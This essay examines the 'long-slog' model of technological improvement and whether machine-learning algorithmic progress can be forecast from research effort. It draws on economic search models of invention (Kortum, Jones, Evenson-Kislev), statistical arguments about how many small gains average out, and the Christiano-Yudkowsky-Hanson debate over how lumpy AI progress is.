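# Predicting algorithmic progress from research effort: the long-slog model of technological improvement

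## What the long-slog model claims

The long-slog model describes how a mature technology improves. Many researchers work through a stock of possible improvements and take the easy ones first. The remaining improvements are small and plentiful, so the technology improves at a fairly steady rate that depends on how much research people do. For machine learning, the model offers a way to forecast how quickly algorithms will get better from the number of researchers, their budgets and their computers. "Long slog" is only a descriptive label. People have mostly argued for the parts of the model separately, and some who accept one part reject another.

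### The forecasting problem

AI forecasters usually project computing power, or compute, separately from algorithms. Compute is easier to project because its causes are visible. Companies announce their planned spending, chip prices have a long record, and dividing spending by price gives a rough figure for the largest training run a few years ahead. Algorithmic progress has no such visible driver. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats algorithmic progress as one more projection beside investment and hardware efficiency, and lets the user adjust it.

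Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 shows how much can ride on that projection. Cotra estimated when AI would reach human-level generality, and her central date fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with later figures from Epoch AI. She came close on spending and chip prices. For algorithms she had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 200%, which is a threefold gain. Over five years 1.3 compounds to 3.7 and 3 compounds to 243, so this one input put the forecast out by a factor of about 65. (The threefold figure has wide error bars of its own.)

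Cotra started from a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months, or roughly a 1.7-fold gain a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any of the other three. More time might not have helped much, because the method did not model what causes progress, so it could not predict what would happen if the field grew tenfold or if half the researchers left.

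A more basic objection is that it seems odd to claim to know when an innovation will come. As the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out, an innovation is by definition something that nobody knows yet. A defender of the long-slog model can answer that it forecasts total progress, not individual innovations, much as an insurer can set a premium without knowing whose house will burn down next year. Much of the dispute is over whether inventions, like house fires, are predictable in aggregate.

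### Algorithmic progress, effective compute and research effort

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If methods improve threefold a year, a level of performance that takes 90 units of compute to reach now will take 30 units in a year and 10 in two years. An innovation's *compute efficiency gain* is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. In this example, the gains accumulate to three after one year and nine after two.

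*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. If a company keeps using 90 units per run, after two years it has 810 units of effective compute, because building the same system with the original methods would have taken 810 units.

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because measured figures usually include gains from better training data. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks these may be most of the total. The arithmetic above assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some innovations, which Ho calls scale-dependent, save proportionally more in larger runs, and these are a problem for the long-slog model.

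Even with the definition settled, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes several choices that change the measured rate. In image recognition, the time it takes for the required compute to halve can differ about tenfold depending on the target accuracy. The rate also depends on whether one measures how much more compute the old methods would need to match the new result, or how much less the new methods need to match the old one. Both measures are valid, but they can give different results. Suppose the 2020 methods would need 1,000 units of compute to match what the 2024 methods achieve with 10, and the 2024 methods need only 1 unit to match what the 2020 methods achieved with 10. The first measure gives a hundredfold improvement over the four years, and the second gives a tenfold improvement.

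*Research effort* is the input to research in a given period, measured by the number of researchers, spending, the compute used to try out ideas (experiment compute), or some mix of these. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which sets out an effort-based model of AI progress, uses the number of human researchers in the field. Other models, according to Ho, add experiment compute. The choice matters because the number of researchers and the stock of chips can grow at very different rates. Forecasters have to measure effort independently of progress, because if they infer effort from results, they can fit the model to any history.

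### Three separate claims

The long-slog model bundles together three claims:

1. *Gains get harder to find.* Each further proportional improvement takes more research than the one before.
2. *Progress gets steadier.* As more people work on more and smaller improvements, good and bad luck average out.
3. *Effort sets the pace.* Progress depends on how much research people do, and the passing of years contributes nothing by itself.

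Astral Codex Ten's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* uses foragers to illustrate why gains get harder. On their first day at a new camp, they gather whatever grows beside it. Each day after that they have to go a little further, until they spend most of the day walking. They bring home less per hour, though they are as skilled as ever.

A fall in output per researcher does not prove depletion, though. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) considers depletion alongside two other explanations for why far more scientists have not brought far more progress. Perhaps only a few exceptional people matter, so a field with five geniuses and 500,000 competent careerists advances no faster than one with five of each. Or perhaps institutions got worse, and scientists lose their time to grant applications and overlong junior posts. Head count does not set the pace if the first explanation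 is right. If worse institutions are the cause, better ones could restore the old productivity, which no reform could do if the cause were depletion.

Any one of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. For example, only the claim that gains get harder would hold in a field that advances through a handful of great discoveries, each more difficult than the last, which only a few exceptional people can make. Progress would come in jumps separated by longer and longer gaps, and hiring more researchers would not shorten the gaps.

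Progress can be steady without depending on the number of engineers. For example, thousands of engineers might each add small improvements from a supply that never runs low, but be unable to test them until the next, larger generation of computers arrives. Total improvement would rise smoothly, but doubling the number of engineers would lengthen the queue of untested improvements without speeding up progress.

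If progress depends on effort alone, it can work like a lottery in which every researcher-year has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a tenfold gain. A hundred researchers will average one such gain per decade and two hundred will average two, so effort exactly determines the average pace. But the hundred researchers still have a 37% chance of finding none in a given decade and a 26% chance of finding two or more.

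These are toy cases, but something like the second may have happened in machine learning. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training (the main, data-heavy stage of building a language model) to scale-dependent innovations. If so, measured progress rose smoothly in large part because companies kept buying more compute. The number of researchers rose over the same years, so it would fit the progress curve without having caused much of the progress.

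The effects of effort and time are hard to tell apart for a similar reason. If the number of researchers has doubled every three years for two decades, trends fitted to the date and to effort will match the past equally well. The two forecasts diverge only when hiring stalls or surges. If gains get harder and the workforce stops growing, the date-based forecast continues at the old rate, while the effort-based forecast slows. Forethought is interested in the opposite case, in which AI systems take over AI research and effort jumps.

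A forecaster can't work out the rate of progress from its steadiness alone. Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress. Her forecast still missed because she had the wrong rate. A forecaster needs the claims about effort and difficulty to estimate the rate, and the claim about steadiness to judge how far to trust that estimate over a few years.

### What counts as mature

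The model applies only to mature technologies. Here, a technology is mature when many people work on it, they agree on how to measure its performance, and earlier workers have already made the easy gains. By contrast, according to AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and the technology then improves very quickly.

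The fullest argument over whether machine learning qualifies is an online discussion from late 2021 between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, with comments from others. Carl Shulman, one of the commenters, argued that past technologies with thousands or millions of contributors have progressed smoothly enough for the law of large numbers (the theorem that the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value) to hold as a first approximation. Cotra used the Wright brothers to explain Christiano's view that smooth progress should be expected only in measures that many people are trying to improve. Their first flight was a leap in height flown, which almost nobody was working on, but it did not suddenly change the cost of travelling a mile, which a great many people were trying to reduce.

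Christiano added that big wins become less likely as an industry grows. He said he would be surprised by a clever idea that helped more than using four times as much compute, and that the size of jump that would surprise him was shrinking each year. In machine translation, which he considered relatively crowded, a tenfold saving in compute would now be evidence against his view.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it on translation. Christiano looked up the original comparisons during the discussion and read them as a saving of about a hundredfold for English to German and about tenfold for English to French. He conceded that this counted against his view but still predicted that such gains would become rarer. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size.

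A fair test of Christiano's view has to specify beforehand what the field includes and how crowded it is, because if people can redefine the field after every surprise, the model cannot fail. For example, one could defend the view, perhaps correctly, by saying that translation was not yet crowded in 2017, or that the relevant field was neural translation, which was newer and smaller.

Machine learning has since become far more crowded. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data-related costs alone. The field looks less mature in its agreed measures of progress, because benchmarks saturate too fast to track a trend for long. How far the easy gains have been used up depends on the part of the field. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats making existing language models run more efficiently as a category of work with a ceiling, as one would expect if the easy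 gains there were running out. Training models to reason at length before they answer is much newer, and Epoch AI has too little public data on this stage of training to work out a reliable trend. It seems more sensible to call some parts of the field mature than to argue about the whole.

### The view that progress waits on breakthroughs

The main rival to the long slog is the view that progress depends on a few rare insights. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning, hierarchical planning and data efficiency. It argues that how far away human-level AI is depends on how long each takes to solve, which is hard to predict because basic science is hard to predict. Yudkowsky held a milder version of this view in the 2021 discussion. He thought at least one more big insight would be necessary, perhaps two to four, and did not expect a pile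 of shallow ones to be enough. Like Cotra, he used the Wright Flyer as an example. One day it flew, and he thought nobody at the time could have predicted that from trends in transport.

Part of this disagreement is about how to count insights. Yudkowsky cited the discovery of how to train deep networks without the training signal exploding or dying away as one big insight. Christiano replied that the same history looked like an accumulation of small ones, such as residual connections, better activation functions and batch normalisation, which mostly came from different places. Neither could settle the question from this history, because the size of a step depends on how finely one divides the progress. Gains in compute efficiency at least give both sides a common unit for measuring it.

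The evidence in that unit is mixed. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, cites a large literature in which most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, and thinks AI has so far followed this pattern. But MIT FutureTech found that most of the innovations it tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold, under a tenth of the total improvement it extrapolated to 2025.

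Progress since the 2021 discussion has favored the long-slog model. According to Astral Codex Ten, there had been no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind by early 2026, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 counts as a bend in one trend. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if big insights come once a decade on average, there is about a 60% chance of seeing none in any given five years.

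## Why improvements get harder to find

Gains can get harder to find even if researchers don't take the easy ones first. When researchers test candidates at random, each success raises the standard that the next candidate has to meet, so successes become rarer. Economists have built models of invention on this observation since the 1970s. These models make the claim precise and show which assumptions it needs.

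### Research as search

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a series of draws from a probability distribution. In their main example, plant breeders test a batch of candidate varieties, and each variety's yield is a draw from the range of yields that present methods could produce. The best variety in the batch replaces the one in use only if it has a higher yield.

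New records become rarer as independent draws accumulate. The first draw is always a record, the second has a one-in-two chance of being one, the third one in three, and so on, because each draw so far is equally likely to be the best. After 1,000 draws, the next has about a one-in-1,000 chance. These chances are the same whatever the shape of the distribution. Adding them up gives an average of about three records in the first ten draws, five in the first hundred, seven or eight in the first thousand and 14 in the first million.

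*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) applies this arithmetic to patents. In the model, inventors can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The rate of patenting then equals current research divided by the accumulated stock of past research. To keep patenting constant, an economy has to increase its research by a constant percentage each year. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), uses this result to explain why US patenting stayed roughly flat over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

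### From the tail to the growth rate

The distribution affects the size of records but not their number. The size depends on the upper tail, meaning how quickly candidates become rarer as they get better.

Suppose that the tail is a power law with exponent *a*, so the chance that a draw exceeds a level *x* is $1/x^a$. With *a* = 2, candidates that are twice as good are four times as rare. After *N* draws, the best one so far, *Z*, will typically be near the level that one draw in *N* exceeds. (Luck can put it well above or below.) Setting $1/Z^a$ equal to $1/N$ gives

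$$Z = N^{1/a}$$

With *a* = 2, quadrupling all the research ever done doubles performance.

An exponential tail is much thinner. The chance of exceeding *x* is $e^{-x}$, and the same step gives $Z = \ln N$, so each tenfold increase in *N* adds about 2.3 to the best draw. The best draw from a normal distribution grows even more slowly with *N*.

| Draws so far | Power-law tail, *a* = 2 | Exponential tail | Normal distribution |
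|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 4.8 |

The columns are in different units (multiples of the worst possible draw, multiples of the average draw, and standard deviations above the average), so only the change down each column is meaningful.

The power-law case leads directly to a growth rate. Let *E* be research effort, counted in draws per year. The stock of past draws then grows by a fraction *E/N* each year. Because *Z* is *N* to the power 1/*a*, a small percentage rise in *N* brings 1/*a* times that percentage rise in *Z*. Substituting $Z^a$ for *N* gives

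$$\text{growth rate of } Z = \frac{E}{aN} = \frac{E}{a\,Z^a}$$

The better the technology already is, the more effort the same percentage gain takes. If *a* = 2, a team that makes 100 draws a year will have made 1,000 after ten years, and performance will be growing by 5% a year. After 20 years growth will be down to 2.5%, and after 40 years to 1.25%, though the team works as hard as ever. To hold growth at 5%, the team's effort would have to grow by 10% a year. In general, effort has to grow *a* times as fast as performance. The returns to research, *r*, are the long-run growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of effort, so *r* = 1/*a*.

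With an exponential tail, effort that grows by a constant percentage adds only a constant amount to performance each year, so the percentage growth in performance falls towards zero. Kortum proves that in his model only a power law turns a constant flow of patents into steady percentage growth, because the proportional size of an improvement must not depend on how good the technology already is. Under a power law with *a* = 2, a record typically beats the previous one by about 65%, whether the previous one was 10 or 1,000. With an exponential tail, the average margin is always 1, which is a large gain on a record of 2 but a small one on a record of 14.

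The logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail. So if the factor by which innovations cut training compute follows a power law, the number of tenfold savings, which is the base-10 logarithm of that factor, follows an exponential distribution. Both descriptions are correct, but a forecaster can easily take the tail from one measure and the growth rate from the other, which gives a meaningless result.

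Real researchers also do better than they would by drawing at random. A commenter on the online post *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* suggests that high-impact discoveries tend to come early because people look for them and because there are more ways to stumble upon them. This makes early progress faster than in the random model and leaves less to find later. The random model is useful because it shows that returns would fall even if high-impact discoveries didn't tend to come early.

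### When ideas build on one another

So far, each draw has left the stock of candidate ideas unchanged. But new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) builds a model around this fact, which the economists Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman had stressed in the 1990s. In Weitzman's 1998 model, as Jones describes it, possible combinations multiply so fast that growth is limited by people's capacity to work through them, never by their number.

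Jones imagines a cookbook in which each recipe either includes or omits each ingredient, so ten ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes, 20 make about a million, and 30 make more than a billion. Researchers draw on this pool of recipes, but every ingredient they add also doubles it. If the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, the quality of the best one rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to the number of ingredients. A tenfold rise in the number of recipes now takes three or four more ingredients, whereas in the simpler model a tenfold rise in candidates would have taken ten times as much accumulated research.

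Even with combinatorial search, steady percentage growth requires more and more researchers. If a fixed staff adds a fixed number of ingredients each year, performance rises by a fixed amount and percentage growth falls. Jones gets steady percentage growth because the number of researchers in his model grows exponentially. If the distribution of recipe quality has a power-law tail instead of an exponential one, the same search makes growth explode.

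Adding a thirtieth ingredient creates half a billion new recipes, more than anyone can evaluate. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations at a glance, such as chicken ice cream, an example he borrows from the economist George Akerlof. He compares this to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move among an enormous number of lines. This is an analogy more than evidence, but it suggests where progress could speed up. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model what happens if AI gets much better at predicting which combinations are worth trying. Each researcher could then search more of the possible combinations, so counting researchers would understate research effort.

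Patent counts are a rough way to choose between the two models. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of fairly large improvements is enough for steady growth, while in Jones's, improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. Kortum could point to about 40,000 patents granted to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones reports that the figure had reached 186,000 by 2019, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. He calculates that under Kortum's model this increase would have raised economic growth eightfold, which did not happen.

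Patent law changed over the same period, so a patent in 2019 may represent a smaller advance than one in 1985. Jones therefore looks at "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified by comparing each patent's text with those of earlier and later patents. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over about a century, but it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then jumped. This is modest evidence for many small improvements rather than a constant flow of large ones.

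### Designs with connected parts

Recombination produces more candidate designs, but connections between the parts of a design make successful candidates rarer. An engineer who fits a heavier engine to an aircraft may also have to change the wing and the landing gear. James McNerney and others modelled this problem in 2011, building on a search model of manufacturing costs that John Muth published in 1986.

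In a simplified version of the model, each attempt to redesign a part gives it a random cost between 0 and 1. If a part stands alone and its cost is already 0.1, an attempt has a one in ten chance of improving it. Now suppose that changing any one of three parts means redesigning all three, and that a redesign succeeds only if all three get cheaper. If each already costs 0.1, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

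In the long run, the total number of attempts must roughly double to halve the cost of a stand-alone part, and must grow about eightfold to halve the cost of the linked group. If performance is one divided by cost, this is the power-law model again, with *a* equal to the number of linked parts.

The model thus attributes *a* to something engineers can influence. If they split a tangled design into modules that they can improve separately, progress speeds up even without more staff or a new discovery. A forecast based only on effort would miss this speedup.

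### Whether the stock refills

A new method can open a fresh stock of improvements, which is the most serious challenge to the depletion story. Evenson and Kislev started from such a case. Breeders at a station in Barbados had been making random crosses of sugarcane since the late nineteenth century. They released ten important varieties from 1902 to 1912, then one from 1914 to 1928. In 1929 they began a second programme, choosing the parents to strengthen particular traits, and released 14 important varieties from it in a decade.

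Over that decade, the old programme needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. The new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. The fall in the new programme's success rate is based on 14 varieties, so it could be luck, but the gap between the programmes is much too big to be luck. Both ran at the same station in the same years, so a general decline in institutions or in the quality of scientists can't easily explain the gap, although the station may have put its best breeders on the new work.

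Evenson and Kislev attribute such refills to basic research, which can raise the average quality of the candidates, widen their range or open new technologies to search. If basic research raises the average at a steady rate and the amount of applied research stays constant, the technology eventually improves at the same rate as the average.

Suppose the average candidate variety yields 1 unit more than the worst, and basic research raises the whole distribution by 0.1 units a year. If breeders run one trial a year, the yield of the variety in use settles at about 2.3 units above that of the worst candidate; if they run five, it settles at about 3.9 units above. In both cases, yields then rise by 0.1 units a year. Five times as much applied research therefore produces a one-off gain of 1.6 units but no lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

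This counts against the claim that effort sets the pace. A forecaster who counted only the breeders would expect a hiring boom to speed up progress, but in the long run it would not. One reply is that basic research also takes effort, so the forecaster should count basic researchers too. That helps only if refills respond to effort in a regular way.

The best evidence that the supply of possible improvements can be replenished comes from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties in developing countries from the 1960s on. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) studies national breeding programmes for five crops between 1965 and 1996. International research centres supplied these programmes with new breeding material, which the paper calls "recharge". The centres employed under 5% of the scientists, but across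 a wider set of ten crops, their crosses produced 36% of the new varieties.

By the paper's estimates, 10% more breeders produced only about 2% more new varieties in wheat and 7% more in rice. Increasing both breeders and breeding material by 10% produced about 12% more in rice and 15% more in potatoes. Beans and maize also showed no diminishing returns when both increased, but wheat did, with a gain of only 5%. These figures count new varieties and don't measure how much better each one was. The equation also assumes that each extra breeder adds less than the one before, so the diminishing returns to breeders alone partly reflect that assumption. Still, the results are hard to explain as breeders using up one fixed stock of breeding material.

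Jones's more radical answer is to drop refills and posit a single fixed distribution that covers every past, present and future technology. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor, because those were among its ingredients. A seemingly new stock is then part of the same search.

That may well be right, but it makes depletion very hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the new stock was there all along. In practice, how often refills happen matters more than what we call them. If a field gets many small refills every year, the fitted exponent already reflects them. If it gets one large refill every 20 years, a model fitted between refills will miss the next one. In slides for a talk, Jones himself sketches different futures that continue from the same past, in which ideas become easier to find, arrive in waves set off by general-purpose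 technologies, or run out.

### The unseen part of the tail

After trying 1,000 candidates, researchers have learned almost nothing about the one-in-a-million candidates that much more research might reach. Kortum chose a power law for inventions because steady productivity growth required it, so the model's fit to steady growth is not evidence for the power law. He does not claim to have observed one, and he notes that a direct test would need data on individual inventions.

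His attempts to estimate the exponent show how loose the constraint is. When he sets it to match the growth of research staff and productivity, the model predicts a larger share of resources going to research than actually does. If he instead takes it from statistical studies of research and productivity, the model can match the share, but industrial research explains only 10–20% of productivity growth. Those studies imply an *a* above 10, which would mean doubling all past research raises productivity by about 7% at most.

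Short-range forecasts need less information. If research effort has long grown by 25% a year, the accumulated stock of research roughly triples in five years. A forecaster can look up how much performance rose the last time the stock tripled and expect a similar gain over the next five years, or slightly less in case the tail is thinning. This extrapolates only modestly beyond what researchers have already sampled.

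According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but AI that can do the work of human researchers would raise that rate enormously. If such a sudden surge increased the stock of research a thousandfold, the forecast would depend on a part of the tail that nobody has sampled.

### Depletion, duplication or weaker researchers

Duplication can also lower output per researcher. If ten teams test the same candidate, they have made only one draw between them. Jones allows for this with a parameter, lambda, which is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. A growing field may also have to hire less able people, which lowers average output.

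Patent counts could also fall because companies patent a smaller share of their inventions than they used to, a possibility Kortum considers. An earlier paper of his concluded that this must partly explain the fall in patents per researcher, but surveys of research managers don't support that conclusion.

A shrinking field would help to separate these three causes. After a random half of the researchers left, output per remaining researcher should rise at once if duplication was the problem, because fewer people would be testing the same candidates. It should stay low if the stock of undiscovered improvements is depleted. If weaker recruits are the cause, average output should fall while the best researchers' output holds up, whereas depletion lowers theirs too. Fields rarely shrink this way, and all three causes may operate together.

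While effort grows smoothly, a forecaster may not need to separate the three causes. Each reduces what an extra researcher adds, and a single exponent fitted to the past can capture their combined effect. Separating them matters when the kind of effort changes. Thousands of copies of one AI system would all be equally able, so weak recruits would no longer be a problem. But the copies might well think of the same ideas, so they could duplicate each other's work more than people do.

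## When many small improvements add up to a steady rate

Falling returns slow progress but don't necessarily make it erratic. Even if each gain is harder to find than the last, a field can advance almost as fast this year as it did last year, provided enough gains arrive for good and bad luck to cancel out. The number needed depends on how much the gains differ in size and whether they arrive independently.

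### The averaging argument

Compute efficiency gains multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. A threefold gain over a year has a natural log of about 1.1, which is the sum of the logs of the year's separate improvements.

Suppose the number of improvements in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*, as it does when they turn up independently at a constant average rate. Let the standard deviation of their sizes be *c* times the average size. The relative spread of the year's total (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is then

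$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c^2}{n}}$$

The 1 comes from luck in how many improvements arrive, and the $c^2$ from luck in how big they are.

A natural value to try is *c* = 1, because if the factors by which innovations cut training compute follow a power law, their logs follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The spread in a year's progress is then about 14% of the mean in a field with 100 improvements a year, and about 71% in a field with four. If both fields average 1.1 a year in natural logs, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is a 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold gain in the first field and a 1.4-fold to 6.5-fold gain in the second.

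Luck also averages out over time. In the field with four improvements a year, the spread is 32% over five years and falls to 14% over 25 years, the same as the other field's spread over one year.

More researchers make progress steadier only if they produce more improvements per year, and under the random-search model they may not. In that model, the average number of improvements to a single part each year equals the growth rate of the stock of past research. If the stock grows by 10% a year, the part gets about one improvement per decade, whether ten people work on it or ten thousand. A technology with 1,000 parts that people can improve separately would get about 100 improvements a year, so its steadiness would come more from the number of parts than from the number of researchers.

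### When a few gains dominate

A hundred improvements a year make progress steady only if *c* is modest. A field might have 100 small improvements a year, averaging 1% each, plus a one-in-ten chance each year of a discovery that cuts compute tenfold. These discoveries would supply only about a fifth of average progress, but they would raise the yearly spread from 14% to 60%. The gain would be 2.7-fold in a typical year and 27-fold in about one year in ten. In this field, *c* would be about 6.

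With a heavy tail, the standard deviation may not be finite. Suppose the chance that an improvement's log gain exceeds a large value *x* falls in proportion to $1/x^k$. If *k* is above 2, the formula still works. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the average still converges, but slowly, because the typical error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-1/k)}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error normally takes four times as many improvements, but it takes eight times as many at *k* = 1.5 and 64 times as many at *k* = 1.2.

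If *k* is 1 or below, the gains have no finite mean for their average to settle towards. At *k* = 0.5, the total is on average only about twice the largest single gain, even with thousands of gains.

This would require a very strange distribution of compute savings. At *k* = 1, savings of more than a hundredfold would be half as common as savings of more than tenfold, and savings of more than ten-thousandfold would be half as common as savings of more than a hundredfold. Heavy tails are more plausible for quantities that people don't usually measure in logs, such as profits or lives saved. In machine learning, a few innovations seem to account for much of the measured gain, so the more realistic worry is that *c* is large.

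### When gains arrive together

The formula also assumes that improvements are independent. Suppose instead that a field makes a fixed number of improvements each year and that the sizes of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. As that number grows, the relative spread of their total falls towards $c\sqrt{\rho}$ but never below it. With *c* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.1, this limit is 32%, the same spread as ten independent improvements would have. Going from 100 improvements a year to 10,000 lowers the spread only from 33% to 32%.

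A correlation that size has several plausible causes. A new generation of chips can make many shelved ideas practical at once, and a funding cut can stop many projects in the same month. If many innovations help only in larger training runs, as MIT FutureTech's results suggest, a delay to the next big run delays the benefits of all of them.

### Steady around what?

Averaging keeps progress close to its mean, but it doesn't determine what the mean is or how long it will last. Suppose a field makes 100 improvements every year, and their average size shrinks by 10% a year as the easy ones run out. The random spread stays at 14%, but over ten years the annual gain falls smoothly from threefold to about 1.5-fold.

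Steadiness makes such a decline easier to spot. In a field with a 14% spread, a year 30% below expectations is about two standard deviations low, which is reason to suspect the mean has fallen. In the field with a 71% spread, it would take 25 years of data to show the same shortfall as clearly.

### Sums and best draws

So far, we have treated progress as a sum of gains, but some measures depend only on the best candidate. For example, the record for the warmest superconductor depends on one material, and the runners-up add nothing to it.

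If candidates have a power-law tail with exponent *a* = 2, the best of *N* draws has an 80% chance of falling between 0.66 and 3.1 times the square root of *N*, which is 6.6 to 31 after 100 draws and 660 to 3,100 after a million. In both cases the top of the range is 4.7 times the bottom, so the extra research raises the record without making it proportionally more predictable. Whenever the stock of draws triples, in a young field or an old one, there is a one-in-three chance that none of the new draws beats the existing best.

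Language models improve partly by combining many separate improvements and partly by using the best basic architecture found so far, since each model usually has only one. So a forecaster can't assume that all of their progress will be steady just because many small improvements average out.

### The dispute over small steps

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about how lumpy AI progress will be. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts their debate that year in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected gradual progress like that of the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next.

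In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson explains why the lumpiness of progress matters for forecasting. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, it has a half-percent chance of arriving every year, including next year. If it depends on many small steps, it will take about two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%. Hanson thinks innovation usually works much more like the second case. He adds that a big insight usually needs many small complementary ones before it is useful, which spreads out its effect.

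As evidence, he recalls a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He also points out that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that this pattern is about the same in every academic field.

The citation evidence seems weak. Real advances are probably lumpier in some fields than in others, so a citation pattern that is the same in every field may have more to do with how academics cite than with what they discover. Hanson has acknowledged that lumpy and smooth fields would look identical if citations depended on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance, but he thinks citations are unlikely to work that way.

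Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. In the 2021 discussion, he and Yudkowsky tested this claim on the board game Go. Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a top professional in 2016, broke the trend in playing strength though it contained little new technology. Christiano noted that Go programs had been gaining about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. He first estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about five years ahead of that trend, then settled on about ten after recalculating with a different rating scale.

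Christiano explained AlphaGo's jump by saying that hardly anyone had been working on Go, whereas chess programs had attracted more effort and improved more smoothly. Hanson also accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks it was no bigger than others in the past 70 years of computing. Christiano's explanation is plausible, but he gave it after the event, and his estimate of the jump doubled during one conversation.

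Yudkowsky also argued that smooth inputs can produce sudden results. In a nuclear pile, each neutron sets off a reaction that releases more neutrons. A tiny engineering change can raise the size of each generation of neutrons from 0.999 to 1.001 times the last, and a reaction that would have died out then grows without limit. He agreed that world economic output is smooth, since it adds up more small things than almost any other measure, but he suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them.

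Christiano denied that his side had cherry-picked its examples. He said that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, and that in important fields people invest heavily in it before it catches up. A forecaster can then watch two smooth curves and estimate where they will cross. He thought nuclear weapons were the most extreme example that AI could plausibly resemble.

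Their positions conflict less over algorithmic efficiency than over what AI systems can do. Even if the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell smoothly for years, an ability that depends on it could still appear suddenly.

### Where the field ends

As the transformer example showed, Christiano's claim depends on how broadly one defines a field. A commenter on the 2021 discussion pointed out that heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers started working on it, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded.

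Another commenter replied that the claim implies this, because progress should be jumpy in narrow fields and smoother in a broad field, which averages over many narrow ones. The first commenter accepted this but asked how to weight the narrow fields in that average. The Manhattan Project might be a small jump in an average over all military technologies, yet its effects were enormous.

Suppose a field has 100 subfields, and one carries half the weight while the other 99 share the rest equally. If all 100 are equally erratic, their weighted average is no steadier than the average of four equally weighted subfields.

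The first commenter also thought that Christiano had cause and effect the wrong way round. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of people because they don't need to be exceptional to contribute, while a field with a few large improvements attracts only the few who can make them. If so, the number of people in a field reflects the kind of progress available now and is little help in predicting a leap. Hiring more people also wouldn't make progress steady in a field that depends on a few large improvements. A field that many people entered for outside reasons, such as a war, would help to show which way the causation runs.

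The commenter who expected narrow fields to be jumpy had also suggested a model with one parameter for how lumpy the available discoveries are and another for total effort, which correspond roughly to *c* and *n*. In these terms, the objection is that *n* tends to be large where *c* is small, so a forecaster who counts only researchers may credit them with steadiness that comes from the discoveries being less lumpy.

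### Why machine learning has looked smooth

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought machine learning progress had been fairly consistent from year to year in the areas people focus on. This puzzled him because the field has had relatively few important advances, which should have made progress spiky. He offered several possible explanations but didn't claim to have tested them.

A technology may improve steadily because it has many parts, as an aircraft does, and the luck of teams working on different parts averages out. Greenblatt doubted that current AI designs have many parts worth improving separately. But training them also involves hardware, optimised code, methods for spreading work across many chips, and many adjustable settings, all of which engineers can improve.

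Discoveries may also be small and numerous even when they all concern the same part. A commenter who found this the most convincing explanation added that variance falls as more people search, since each has a roughly independent chance of finding something.

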